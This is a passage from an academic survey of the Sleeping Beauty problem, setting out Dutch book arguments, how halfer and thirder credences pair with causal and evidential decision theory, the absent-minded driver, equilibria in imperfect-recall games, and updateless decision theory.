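Halpern had drawn the opposite conclusion from a Dutch book of his own. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, explains what is wrong with it. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that pays 15 on Heads and costs 15 on Tails. On Monday, the bookmaker offers one that costs 20 on Heads and pays 10 on Tails, which a thirder regards as fair. (A tiny bonus on each bet would make her strictly prefer to accept.) If she takes each bet once, she loses 5 on either result. But if she knows that the bookmaker won't return on Tuesday,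 she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in Heads then rises to 1/2, and she declines. If he does return on Tuesday with the same offer, she wins the second bet twice on Tails and comes out 5 ahead. He can guarantee her loss only by letting her believe that he will return when he won't.

Hitchcock avoided the trick by having the bookmaker sleep and wake whenever Beauty does, so that he never knows more than she does. Briggs thinks the bookmaker's knowledge doesn't matter, since he could mislead her without meaning to. Briggs instead asks whether Beauty would still take the bets if she knew exactly when he would offer them. Bet A passes this test because she knows he offers it at every waking.

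Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002, two years before Hitchcock's article appeared, that a halfer who follows EDT turns down a bet like Hitchcock's because she expects to lose twice on Tails. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, rejected an earlier criticism of Hitchcock by Bradley and Leitgeb but found other serious reasons to doubt his argument. According to Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, they applied Arntzenius's observation to Hitchcock's bets and showed that the Dutch book fails against an EDT halfer.

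To avoid this difficulty, Draper and Pust proposed a new book in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the second bet. She then faces that bet only once however the coin landed, so under EDT she has no matching choice on another day to count. A halfer who follows Lewis gives Heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and 2/3 once she knows that it is Monday, and the bookmaker can exploit the change. Suppose the Sunday bet costs her 10 on Heads and pays 11 on Tails, and the Monday bet pays 8 on Heads and costs 15 on Tails. She accepts both and loses 2 on Heads or 4 on Tails.

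This Dutch book works against Lewis's halfer under either decision theory. It does not work against the double halfer, who still gives Heads 1/2 and so values the second bet at −3.5 and declines it. The book is therefore an argument against Lewis's version of the halfer position, not for 1/3 as such.

Schwarz has recently defended Lewis's view. Ackermans (2026) replies in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* with a new objection that involves no bets. If Beauty dreams during the experiment, her credence in Heads is 1/2 while she is dreaming and falls below 1/2 when she learns that the researchers have woken her today. Ackermans claims to derive this using only principles that Lewis's followers accept.

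### Which credence goes with which theory

The EDT thirder's error on Bet B is to refuse it, which can't lose her money, so the bookmaker has to offer her the other side to exploit her. In this bet, she pays 30 on Heads and receives 10 at each Tails waking. She values it at +3.3, although the policy of accepting it is worth −5. The bookmaker also offers a bet on Sunday that pays her 25 on Heads and costs her 21 on Tails. She accepts every bet and loses 5 on Heads or 1 on Tails. Briggs discovered this kind of Dutch book, using different stakes.

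Briggs then proves that the two remaining pairings are safe. Write P(w) for the probability, before any adjustment for the number of wakings, that the experiment takes course w. Let N(w) be the number of wakings in w that Beauty cannot distinguish from her present one, and X(w) what the bet pays her each time she accepts it. A CDT thirder multiplies the probability of each course by the number of wakings in it. An EDT halfer multiplies the payoff by that number instead. Both therefore accept a bet exactly when

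> Σ P(w) · N(w) · X(w) > 0, summed over the possible courses w

The number of wakings does not affect this calculation for a CDT halfer, but it is squared for an EDT thirder. If Tails led to 100 wakings with 10 at stake each time, a CDT halfer would accept the bet if Heads paid more than 10. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer would require more than 1,000, and the EDT thirder more than 100,000.

The sum is also the expected total from accepting at every waking, calculated with Sunday's probabilities. In the plain Sleeping Beauty case, this means that anyone who bets by the sum is safe from a guaranteed loss. If every bet she accepts has a positive expected total, so does the whole collection, and it therefore cannot lose on both Heads and Tails.

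Briggs's proof also covers an agent who learns something between bets. Briggs compares her with an imaginary agent who bets only once in each course of events, with stakes scaled up to allow for the number of wakings. A theorem Paul Teller published in 1973 implies that no bookmaker can exploit the imaginary agent if she revises her probabilities by conditionalization, the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. Briggs argues that a bookmaker who could exploit the real agent could also exploit the imaginary one.

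The proof assumes that Beauty is certain she bets the same way at all the wakings she cannot tell apart, that her accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that a bet brings her nothing except its stated payoff. It also requires the halfer to be a double halfer, because Draper and Pust's Dutch book still works against a Lewisian halfer.

Conitzer points out the further assumption that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. He argues that if the researchers vary the colour of her room, an EDT agent is open to a Dutch book whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

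Briggs concludes that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers, and argues for the same pairing from scoring rules, which measure how inaccurate a person's beliefs are. A causal theorist who accepts Hitchcock's Dutch book as a test of rationality therefore has a reason to prefer 1/3 to 1/2, while an evidential theorist who accepts it has a reason to prefer 1/2. For someone who has not yet chosen a decision theory, the Dutch book only counts against combining causal theory with 1/2 or evidential theory with 1/3.

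### Schwarz's prisoner's dilemma against oneself

A CDT halfer can accept everything so far and still deny that she has made a mistake. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz defends her with the two-person game mentioned earlier. You and a stranger each have a box. A fair coin decides whether both boxes contain $60 (Heads) or both are empty (Tails). If you open yours, you keep the $60 on Heads and pay $40 on Tails. You also pay $40 if the stranger opens an empty box. You don't care what happens to the stranger, and neither of you can influence the other. Your expected payoffs are as follows.

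| | Stranger opens | Stranger does not open |
|---|---|---|
| You open | −$10 | $10 |
| You do not open | −$20 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which opening your box is defecting and earns you $10 more whatever the stranger does. Schwarz then replaces the stranger with your clone, who will almost certainly do what you do. An EDT agent leaves her box shut because opening it is evidence that the clone opens too. A CDT agent opens hers because she can't affect the clone's choice.

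Schwarz can make the CDT agent's loss certain by selling her a side bet beforehand. The bet costs $65 and pays $140 if the boxes are empty, so its expected value is $5 and everyone should buy it. If both clones then open their boxes, each loses exactly $5 whether the coin lands Heads or Tails. Two EDT clones leave their boxes shut and gain $5 each on average.

Schwarz denies that this makes the EDT agents more rational. On this view, they do better because the game gives them cooperative partners, much as one-boxers do better because Newcomb's predictor gives them a full box. A CDT agent playing against an EDT agent would gain $15 on average. Against another CDT agent she loses $5, but that is the best she can do, since keeping her box shut would have an expected loss of $15.

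In her version of the game, Beauty can buy a bet at each waking that costs $40 and pays $100 on Heads. A halfer's payoff table is the one above, with "the other waking" in place of "the stranger". The side bet on Sunday turns her expected loss into a certain loss of $5. One of Schwarz's readers suggested that he could have skipped the table, since a CDT agent can ignore the other waking and note that the bet has positive value today. Schwarz agreed, but said the shortcut would have hidden the resemblance to the twins' dilemma, which was his main point.

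He gave another reader an argument from the opposite assumption, that declining is the rational choice for a CDT halfer. She could then be confident that she declines on the other day as well. Accepting today would not change that, so it would gain her $60 on Heads and cost her only $40 on Tails, an expected gain of $10. Accepting would therefore be better than declining, contrary to the assumption. She would like to ensure that she declines on both days, but she cannot do so at any waking.

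Schwarz's reply seems right about what CDT recommends to a halfer, but it is less successful as a defence of the halfer's credence. In the game with clones, nobody disputes that the boxes have an even chance of being full, because each clone makes exactly one choice on Heads and one on Tails. The dilemma there arises whatever one thinks about self-locating belief, whereas in Beauty's case it arises only because she gives Heads 1/2. A CDT thirder values today's bet at 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $40, or about −$6.67. Declining is better for her whatever she does on the other day, and it also gives the best total, so she faces no dilemma.

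A CDT halfer can therefore blame her situation for the loss only if 1/2 is the right credence. Schwarz can reply that we should choose credences by the evidence, not by what they earn. This reply blocks the inference from her losses to 1/3, but it doesn't independently support 1/2. Bets that involve no memory loss also raise the more general question of whether a sure loss shows irrationality at all.

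### Why CDT thirders do well in additive games

Briggs's result is about avoiding sure losses. Conitzer proves a stronger result about CDT thirders: in any additive game, a thirder who follows CDT at each waking obtains the highest expected total that any policy could give her. A halfer who follows CDT sometimes obtains a lower expected total.

The proof works by splitting up the total. Additivity makes Beauty's expected total a sum of separate contributions, one for each group of wakings that she cannot tell apart. Suppose she does act a throughout one such group. As judged on Sunday, its contribution is

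> Σ P(r) · π(v, a), summed over the wakings v in the group

where r is the result of the coin toss that leads to waking v, and π(v, a) is what act a pays at v. When she wakes, a CDT agent maximizes the same kind of sum, with her credence that she is now at v in place of P(r). A thirder's credence in v is P(r) divided by K, the expected number of wakings in the group. Dividing every term by the same number cannot change which act comes out best, so what seems best to her at a waking is also best as seen from Sunday.

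The table of Bets A and B illustrates this. The expected number of wakings is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2. The policy of accepting Bet A is worth −4.5, and dividing that by 3/2 gives −3, the CDT thirder's figure. The policy of accepting Bet B is worth 5, and dividing that by 3/2 gives about 3.3.

A halfer divides the probability of Tails between the two Tails wakings, so relative to Heads, each gets half the weight it has in the Sunday calculation. Conitzer shows how this can lower Beauty's expected winnings in a game that involves no sure loss. At each waking she presses Left or Right. Left pays 3 if the coin landed Heads, Right pays 2 if it landed Tails, and the other combinations pay nothing. A CDT halfer compares 1/2 × 3 with 1/2 × 2 and presses Left, for an expected total of 1.5. Always pressing Right has an expected total of 2, because she is paid twice on Tails.

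If Left pays 5 instead of 3, the EDT thirder goes wrong in the other direction. Always pressing Left is now worth 2.5, and always pressing Right is still worth 2. But she values Right at 2/3 × 4, or about 2.7, and Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.7, so she presses Right.

Conitzer's result implies that an agent who achieves the best expected total never accepts a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose, provided that the bets form an additive game and she knows in advance which ones she will face. Beauty can always decline every bet and lose nothing, so the best policy's expected total is never below zero. Milano also defends thirders in *Bayesian Beauty*, but on different grounds, arguing that they satisfy the standard principles of Bayesian rationality when the problem is represented correctly.

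Conitzer's proof has an advantage over Briggs's because it allows Beauty to have different experiences at different wakings. But it depends heavily on additivity, as James Shaw's game shows. The researchers wake Beauty once on Heads and four times on Tails, and each time she presses one of two buttons, Left or Right. On Heads, she gets $400 for pressing Left and $200 for pressing Right. On Tails, she gets $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she presses different buttons at different wakings on Tails, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right on Monday.

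Shaw assumes that Beauty makes the same choice at all her other wakings. If that choice is Left, a CDT thirder values Left today at $160 and Right at $180. If it is Right, she values them at $180 and $200. She therefore always presses Right and gets $200, although always pressing Left has an expected value of $250. This happens partly because the thirder gives full weight, at each of three wakings, to a gain she can make only once. If she otherwise presses Left, pressing Right on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday earns her an extra $100 on Tails.

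Conitzer cannot rule out that some other natural class of games favours halfers, but he doubts that it would be as compelling as the additive games, in which Beauty doesn't need to coordinate with herself. He also allows that a halfer can reject the standard by saying that once she is awake, she should maximize her expected payoff given her current beliefs, and what looked best on Sunday no longer matters. The theorem gives her no reason to change her mind. But it does show that in an additive game, a CDT thirder never has to choose between maximizing her expected payoff once awake and doing what looked best on Sunday, which is an attraction of the view.

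### Betting for long-run growth

All the calculations so far add up expected winnings. Abramowitz rejects this aim for a Beauty who reinvests her money. He illustrates his objection with a coin toss devised by Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, in which Heads increases a player's wealth by 50% and Tails reduces it by 40%. The player's expected wealth after one toss is 1.05 times her starting wealth, so she should play if she wants to maximise expected winnings. But one Heads and one Tails leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times her starting wealth, and if she keeps betting everything she has, she will almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

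Abramowitz therefore has Beauty accept a bet only if it makes her wealth grow in the long run. The same idea can reverse the verdict on Bet B if we read its payoffs as money. Suppose Beauty's wealth is 50. Accepting at each waking takes her to 80 on Heads and to 30 on Tails. Since 80 × 30 is less than 50 × 50, one Heads experiment and one Tails experiment would together shrink her wealth if she risked the same proportion of it in each. If Beauty cares about long-run growth, she should decline Bet B whenever her wealth is below the break-even point of 60, even though the bet's expected value is +5.

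In the game where Beauty stakes a fraction b of her wealth on Tails, Abramowitz finds that the best stake, 1/3, is the same whether she works it out on Sunday or on waking. On Sunday she gives the coin a probability of 1/2 and allows for two bets on Tails. On waking as a thirder she considers a single bet and gives Tails 2/3. Apart from a constant factor, she maximizes the same quantity both times:

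> log(1 − b) + 2 log(1 + b)

He also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that she expects to increase her wealth is safe from Dutch books. Let H and T be the factors by which a bet at a waking multiplies her wealth on Heads and on Tails, and let h and t be the corresponding factors for a bet on Sunday. She accepts the Sunday bet only if h × t is greater than 1, and the waking bet only if H × T² is greater than 1. A sure loss would require both h × H and t × T² to be less than 1, so their product would also be less than 1. But that product equals (h × t) × (H × T²), which is greater than 1 if she accepts both bets.

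This theorem is closely related to Conitzer's result. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If we count Beauty's payoffs in logarithms of wealth, a game with fixed proportional stakes becomes additive, and Conitzer's proof applies to it. Thirding therefore works for a causal theorist for the same reason in both results, although Abramowitz changes why Beauty wants more money.

Halfers can still be led into a sure loss under the new standard. In an example from Abramowitz, with figures rounded, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that doubles her wealth on Tails and costs her 35% of it on Heads. At each waking she can take another bet that adds 50% on Heads and costs 31% on Tails. As a halfer, she accepts because 1.5 × 0.69 = 1.035, which is greater than 1. She finishes with 0.65 × 1.5, or 97.5%, of her original wealth on Heads and 2 × 0.69 × 0.69, or about 95%, on Tails.

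Abramowitz concludes that Beauty is vulnerable as a halfer and invulnerable as a thirder. But his halfer evaluates each waking bet on its own, as a causal theorist would. An EDT halfer expects to take the bet twice on Tails, so she calculates 1.5 × 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.71, and declines. Briggs's pairing of credences with decision theories therefore holds for long-run growth as well as for expected winnings.

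## Variants with coloured rooms and randomised choices

Briggs proved that EDT halfers and CDT thirders are safe from Dutch books when Beauty sees the same thing at every waking and accepts or declines each bet without randomising. If her surroundings vary, a bookmaker can lead an EDT halfer into a sure loss. If the best policy requires randomising, a CDT thirder who already follows it has no reason to leave it, but she may also stick to a much worse policy.

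### Conitzer's coloured rooms

In Conitzer's variant, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and her memory of Monday is erased in between. Two fair coins decide the colour of her room each day. The first has a white side and a black side and decides Monday's colour. The second has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands on "opposite", Tuesday's room is black if Monday's was white, and white if Monday's was black.

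Before Beauty falls asleep, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". He offers nothing in a grey room.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
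| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Room bet on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Room bet on Tuesday | no offer | +9 | +9 | no offer |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

An agent who accepts every bet therefore loses 2 for certain. Everyone accepts the Sunday bet, which has an expected value of +1, so whether an agent takes this loss depends on whether it accepts the room bet.

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She can rule out the course of events in which her room is black and then grey. Each of the other three contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about, and both give each course a credence of 1/3. Her credence that the second coin landed on "opposite" is 2/3. If she follows CDT, she considers only the bet in front of her:

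> 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2

She declines. If she follows EDT, she also asks what accepting would tell her about her choice in a black room. The two rooms are alike in every respect that bears on the bet, so if she accepts here, she almost certainly accepts there as well. On "opposite" she then wins twice:

> 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room, so she loses 2 overall.

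On Sunday, the policy of accepting in both rooms has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. Conitzer attributes the EDT agent's error to a biased selection of cases. When she is in a white room, she has ruled out the only case in which accepting in a black room would lose her money, so she counts her possible winnings in black rooms but not her possible losses there.

Halfing protected the EDT agent when all her wakings were identical, but it doesn't here, because halfers and thirders have the same credences and she still adds the payoff from the other room.

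The same thing happens in a simpler game of Conitzer's that involves no sure loss. Beauty is put in a white room if a three-sided coin lands Heads, a black room if it lands Tails, and each in turn if it lands on its edge. (Conitzer specifies only two situations that Beauty can tell apart, not colours.) Pressing Left pays 3 on Heads or Tails, and pressing Right pays 2 each time on Edge. Always pressing Left has an expected value of 2, compared with 4/3 for always pressing Right. But an EDT agent in a white room gives Heads and Edge a credence of 1/2 each. She values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2, so she presses Right.

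### What a defender of EDT can deny

The Dutch book depends on an assumption that Briggs's proof did not need to consider: Beauty's choice in one room is evidence about her choice in a room that she can tell apart from it. The evidence need not be very strong. If accepting in the white room raises her probability of accepting in the black room by r, the room bet is worth

> 2/3 × 9(1 + r) − 1/3 × 24 = 6r − 2

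and she accepts whenever r is above 1/3.

A defender of EDT can deny that the choices are correlated, perhaps because a brain examination has shown that one part of Beauty's brain makes her decisions in white rooms and another part in black rooms. Conitzer grants that EDT might avoid the objection in that case, but we can just as easily stipulate that the colour doesn't influence the part of her brain that decides. He needs only one fully described case in which EDT fails. He also thinks correlation is the sensible default. If we see Kim treat the person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to someone on her right too.

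The defender could instead dispute the credences. Bostrom assigns observers, or their wakings, to "reference classes" and has the agent reason as if she were a random member of her class. Suppose Beauty puts the white and black wakings in one class and leaves out the grey ones. If the second coin landed grey, the class contains only one waking, which has an even chance of being white. If the coin landed on "opposite", each waking has the same even chance. Seeing white therefore gives her no evidence about the second coin, so her credence in grey stays at 1/2, the room bet is worth −3 even under EDT, and she declines. Conitzer replies that it is hard to justify leaving out the grey room without mentioning the bets, and that credences should not depend on which bets someone offers.

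A third defence is to accept the loss but deny that it shows irrationality, as Schwarz did for the CDT halfer. Conitzer points out that this bookmaker, like Hitchcock's, can sleep and wake along with Beauty, and that she can know his whole plan in advance. Schwarz's excuse, that the CDT halfer could not control the other day, fits this case badly because the EDT agent has no such trouble coordinating with herself. She values the policy of accepting in both rooms at −3 on Sunday, but at +4 in either of the rooms where she can act on it.

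The problem can also arise without amnesia. In another version, two women who think alike share a bank account. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have been in a white room, the other whenever she would have been in a black room, and on "opposite" they wake at the same time in separate rooms. If both follow EDT, they are certain to lose 2 on the same bets. Conitzer is more cautious about calling a pair of agents irrational, since rational people can do badly together in a prisoner's dilemma, although these two women, unlike the prisoners, want the same thing.

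Conitzer considers the argument a serious objection to EDT. A defender might restrict the theory to cases where an act is evidence about the environment, such as a brain lesion or a demon's prediction, rather than about other decisions of the same kind. He doubts that anyone can easily make that distinction coherent.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper also introduced the absent-minded driver, whose road has two exits that look the same. When he reaches the second, he does not remember passing the first. He gets 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. A policy of always exiting therefore gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. To get 4 he must continue at the first exit and leave at the second, and because he cannot tell them apart, he can do this only by randomising.

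Suppose that at each exit he continues with probability p, using a fresh random draw. He leaves at the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so his expected payoff is

> 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. A single coin toss before the journey would not help, since it could never get him the 4.

Would he still want to follow this policy on reaching an exit? If he is a CDT thirder, he reasons as follows. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so on average he arrives at 5/3 exits per journey. His credence that this is the first exit is therefore 1 ÷ 5/3 = 3/5, and his credence that it is the second is 2/5. Exiting now is worth

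> 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

If he continues from the first exit, he will come to the second, where he expects to follow his policy. He will exit there with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second exit, he gets 1. Continuing now is therefore worth

> 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to deviate. Both figures are higher than 4/3 because at an exit he takes into account that he may already have passed the first one, where he could have ended up with nothing.

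CDT permits the best policy here but does not require it. Since the two acts are equally good, the driver would make no mistake by his own lights if he simply exited. But he could not expect to do that at every exit. For a driver who expects to continue with probability p, continuing now is better than exiting now by

> (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

If p is below 2/3, he prefers to continue, and if it is above 2/3, he prefers to exit. He is content to do what he expects to do only when p is exactly 2/3.

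Without a randomising device, he has no stable plan. If he plans to continue at both exits, he gives each exit a credence of 1/2 when he reaches one, so exiting has an expected value of 2 and continuing has a value of 1. If he plans to exit, he knows he must be at the first exit, and continuing would take him to the second, where he expects to exit and get 4. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CDT, which requires an agent to be content with what she expects to do, works badly when she cannot randomise.

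A double halfer who follows EDT reaches the best policy more directly. Every possible journey includes at least one exit, so he learns nothing about which journey he is on by arriving at one. He treats his choice of p here as also settling p at the other exit. He therefore values each p at 4p − 3p², as he did before setting out, and chooses 2/3.

The other two pairings again miss the optimum. An EDT thirder gives double weight to journeys that reach both exits, so he most prefers to continue with a probability of about 0.53, which has an expected value of 1.28 at the start. A CDT halfer who divides each journey's probability equally among its exits would stick only with a probability of about 0.74, which has an expected value of 1.32.

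### Generalised thirding and generalised double halving

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) states the two successful pairings for any finite single-player game in which the player may forget. It represents the game as a tree of possible moves. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player cannot tell apart.

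Generalised thirding gives credences to points in the tree. If the player follows policy μ and finds herself in information set I, her credence that she is at a particular point h in I is

> P(h) = (probability of reaching h under μ) / (expected number of visits to I under μ)

Generalised double halving gives credences to complete courses of the game. If a course z passes through I at least once, her credence in it is

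> P(z) = (probability of z under μ) / (probability of reaching I at least once under μ)

and any other course gets 0. In Sleeping Beauty, the expected number of wakings is 3/2, so the first rule gives Heads 1/2 ÷ 3/2 = 1/3. She is certain to wake at least once, so the second gives 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2. If she learns that it is Monday, her information set contains one waking on Heads and one on Tails. The second rule still gives Heads 1/2, as a double halfer should. Piccione and Rubinstein had already described both rules, under the names "consistency" and "z-consistency".

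Under CDT, the player considers changing only her present choice and assumes that she follows μ everywhere else, including on other visits to the same information set. Under EDT, she considers changing her choice on every visit to that set while following μ at all the others. A policy is an *equilibrium* if a player who follows it never reaches an information set where she would rather do something else. In game theory, a set of strategies is an equilibrium when no player gains by changing only her own. Here, the player's decisions at different times take the place of different players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend this "multiselves" approach to games with several forgetful players and prove that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

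From here on, CDT equilibria are for agents with generalised thirder credences, and EDT equilibria are for generalised double halfers. The central result is that every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues credit it to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer and to earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein.

The driver's case shows why the best policy must be a CDT equilibrium. The slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, which is the numerator of the advantage he saw in continuing. The denominator, 1 + p, is the number of exits he expects to reach. In general, a small increase in the probability of an act changes the overall expected payoff at a rate equal to the act's value for a CDT thirder multiplied by the expected number of visits. So if a CDT thirder saw a better act at some information set, a small shift towards it would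 raise the overall expected payoff, and the policy would not be the best one.

Tewolde and colleagues show that the CDT equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test in optimisation. Roughly, no small change to such a policy raises the expected payoff at a rate above zero. The EDT equilibria satisfy a more demanding test, which is that no change in behaviour at a single information set, however large, raises the expected payoff.

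A CDT thirder is sure to get the best total in additive games, but in games generally she is sure to stick to the best policy only if she already expects to follow it.

The result for EDT is consistent with Conitzer's coloured rooms, because Tewolde and colleagues define EDT so that choices in different information sets are independent. According to them, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide whenever no information set can occur twice in one course of events. Beauty never wakes twice in a room of the same colour in Conitzer's game, so their EDT agent declines the room bet, as a CDT agent does. They have in effect adopted the first of the defences described above. Anyone who thinks that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black room will not find this version of EDT fully evidential.

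### Equilibria that are worse than the best policy

A longer road shows how bad a CDT equilibrium can be. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who passes up to three indistinguishable exits. Leaving at the first or second pays nothing, leaving at the third pays 10, and passing all three pays 1. If he continues with probability c each time, his expected payoff is

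> 10c²(1 − c) + c³ = 10c² − 9c³

The best policy is c = 20/27 (about 0.74), with an expected payoff of about 1.83. Suppose the driver expects to exit every time. When he reaches an exit, he knows it must be the first. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second exit as usual and still get nothing. CDT therefore gives him no reason to continue, although always exiting is the worst policy available. An EDT driver avoids this problem because he believes that whatever c he chooses at this exit, he also chooses at the other two.

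Three Awakenings, the game in which Beauty's payment depends on how often she presses Right, has the same feature. The best policy, pressing Right with a probability of about 15% each day, is a CDT equilibrium. So is pressing Right every day, though it earns less than half as much. Pressing Left every day pays twice as much as pressing Right every day but is not an equilibrium.

EDT can get stuck too when a game has more than one information set. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the player chooses among L, C and R at one information set, which she may visit twice, and between X and Y at another. Writing l, r, x and y for the probabilities of those acts, her expected payoff is

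> 5 × l × r × x + r × y

If she always chooses R and Y, she gets 1. Changing only her first choice cannot help, because with x = 0 the most she can get is r = 1. Changing only her second choice from Y to X reduces her payoff to 0, since she never plays L. The policy is therefore an EDT equilibrium. But if she changed both, playing L and R half the time each and always choosing X, she would get 5/4. Dai's first version of UDT, which chose single acts, failed for a similar reason.

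A bad equilibrium can also amount to a sure loss. If we subtract $200 from every payment in Three Awakenings and treat pressing Right as accepting a bet, Beauty's total depends on how many of the three bets she accepts:

| Bets accepted | Total |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 1 | +$100 |
| 2 | −$200 |
| 3 | −$100 |

The reasoning that led a CDT agent to press Right every day now leads her to accept all three bets and lose $100 for certain, although she could have declined them all and lost nothing. No coin is involved, so it makes no difference whether she is a halfer or a thirder. This does not contradict Conitzer's theorem, because the bets are not additive.

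*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin, 2020) presents a Dutch book against CDT thirders in a generalised Sleeping Beauty scenario. If the argument succeeds, a causal decision theorist is open to a sure loss whether her credence is 1/2 or 1/3, so she loses the reason that Hitchcock's Dutch book seemed to give her for preferring 1/3. Korzukhin concludes that CDT is at fault because it lets an agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible.

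That diagnosis fits the bets just described. If Beauty is certain that she chooses alike every day, she knows that she will not decline today and accept on the other two days. Yet a total loss of $100 looks good because she compares it with the $200 she would lose in that case. A causal theorist can reply that deliberation always involves imagining acts one will not perform, and that Beauty is right to hold her choices on the other days fixed because she cannot affect them. The disagreement is then the same as in Newcomb's problem. But the bets still show that thirding protects CDT from sure losses only in a restricted class of games.

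### How hard it is to find the best policy

An agent could avoid all these traps by working out the best policy in advance. If the player forgets nothing, known methods can do this in a reasonable time even for large games. Tewolde and colleagues show that forgetting makes the problem NP-hard, so an efficient general method for solving it would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. The problem is NP-hard even for games with a single information set and no more than three moves.

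Finding some CDT equilibrium, to within a small error, appears to be easier. For many games, including the absent-minded driver and betting versions of Sleeping Beauty, Tewolde and colleagues place this problem in a class called continuous local search. Such problems can still be hard, but they are not NP-hard unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A program can look for a CDT equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting a policy in whichever direction raises the payoff, because an equilibrium is a point where small adjustments no longer raise it. However, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium of either kind worth at least a given amount.

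Tests on actual games support this. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used 61 problems, some modelled on AI agents tested in simulations they cannot distinguish from the real world, and others on systems that must delete private information. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best solution if it finishes, solved only tiny problems. Methods that look only for CDT equilibria handled much larger ones. The fastest were versions of regret matching, which makes an act more likely the more the agent would have gained by choosing it in earlier rounds of the calculation. They were often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient methods and found policies that were at least as good.

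These results give an agent with limited computing power a reason to settle for a CDT equilibrium in a large game, but not in puzzles like the three-exit road, where anyone can find the best policy with a little algebra.

### Updateless agents and CDT thirders

UDT selects the ex ante optimal policy by definition, so the results above imply that a CDT thirder can always endorse what a UDT agent does in such games. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) proves this in a different framework, where an agent passes through a series of states, receiving an observation and acting in each. She remembers nothing, so her act can depend only on the current observation. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which here weights each state by how often the agent expects to be in it, as generalised thirding does.

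In the proof, Taylor supposes that the agent responds to a certain observation by performing one act slightly more often and another slightly less often. This changes her overall expected utility by the difference in value between the two acts, summed over all the occasions on which she expects to make that observation. A CDT agent with SIA credences compares acts by the same sum. If she finds one act better than another that she sometimes performs under her policy, shifting some probability to the better act improves the whole policy, so UDT would not have chosen the original policy.

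As Taylor notes, the converse is false, because a CDT thirder could stick to some policies that are not the best. Taylor therefore describes UDT in these settings as CDT with SIA credences plus some method for ensuring that the policy is the best overall, not just locally. On the three-exit road, that method can be worth up to 1.83, the difference in value between the best policy and always exiting.

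An agent who follows the best policy might therefore be following either theory, and a tester can tell the theories apart only when the agent fails to follow that policy. The proof also requires everything connected with the agent's choice to be a copy of her in one of the states, so it covers a predictor only if the predictor runs such a copy.

Oesterheld proves a counterpart for EDT in a comment on Taylor's post: every optimal policy is also one that an EDT agent with double-halfer credences could follow. He adds that the result fails if a choice made on one observation is evidence about choices made on another, as in Conitzer's coloured rooms. He tentatively suggests that an agent identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with her. If Beauty in a white room identified with the Beauty who chooses in a black room, she could no longer learn anything about the second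 coin from the colour. She would value the room bet at −3 and decline it. This gives her a reason to group the white and black rooms together that does not depend on particular bets, but it requires her to ignore the colour of the walls, which she can plainly see.

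## Adding a predictor

Taylor's proof that a CDT thirder can endorse every UDT policy applies to problems with a predictor only if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. A memory drug makes such a predictor easy to build, because the agent herself can serve as the copy on an earlier day.

### Newcomb's problem with a memory drug

The blogger jack described the idea in 2009 in a list of ways Newcomb's predictor might work. The experimenter gives the volunteer a drug that impairs short-term memory and tries the experiment on her several times before doing it for real.

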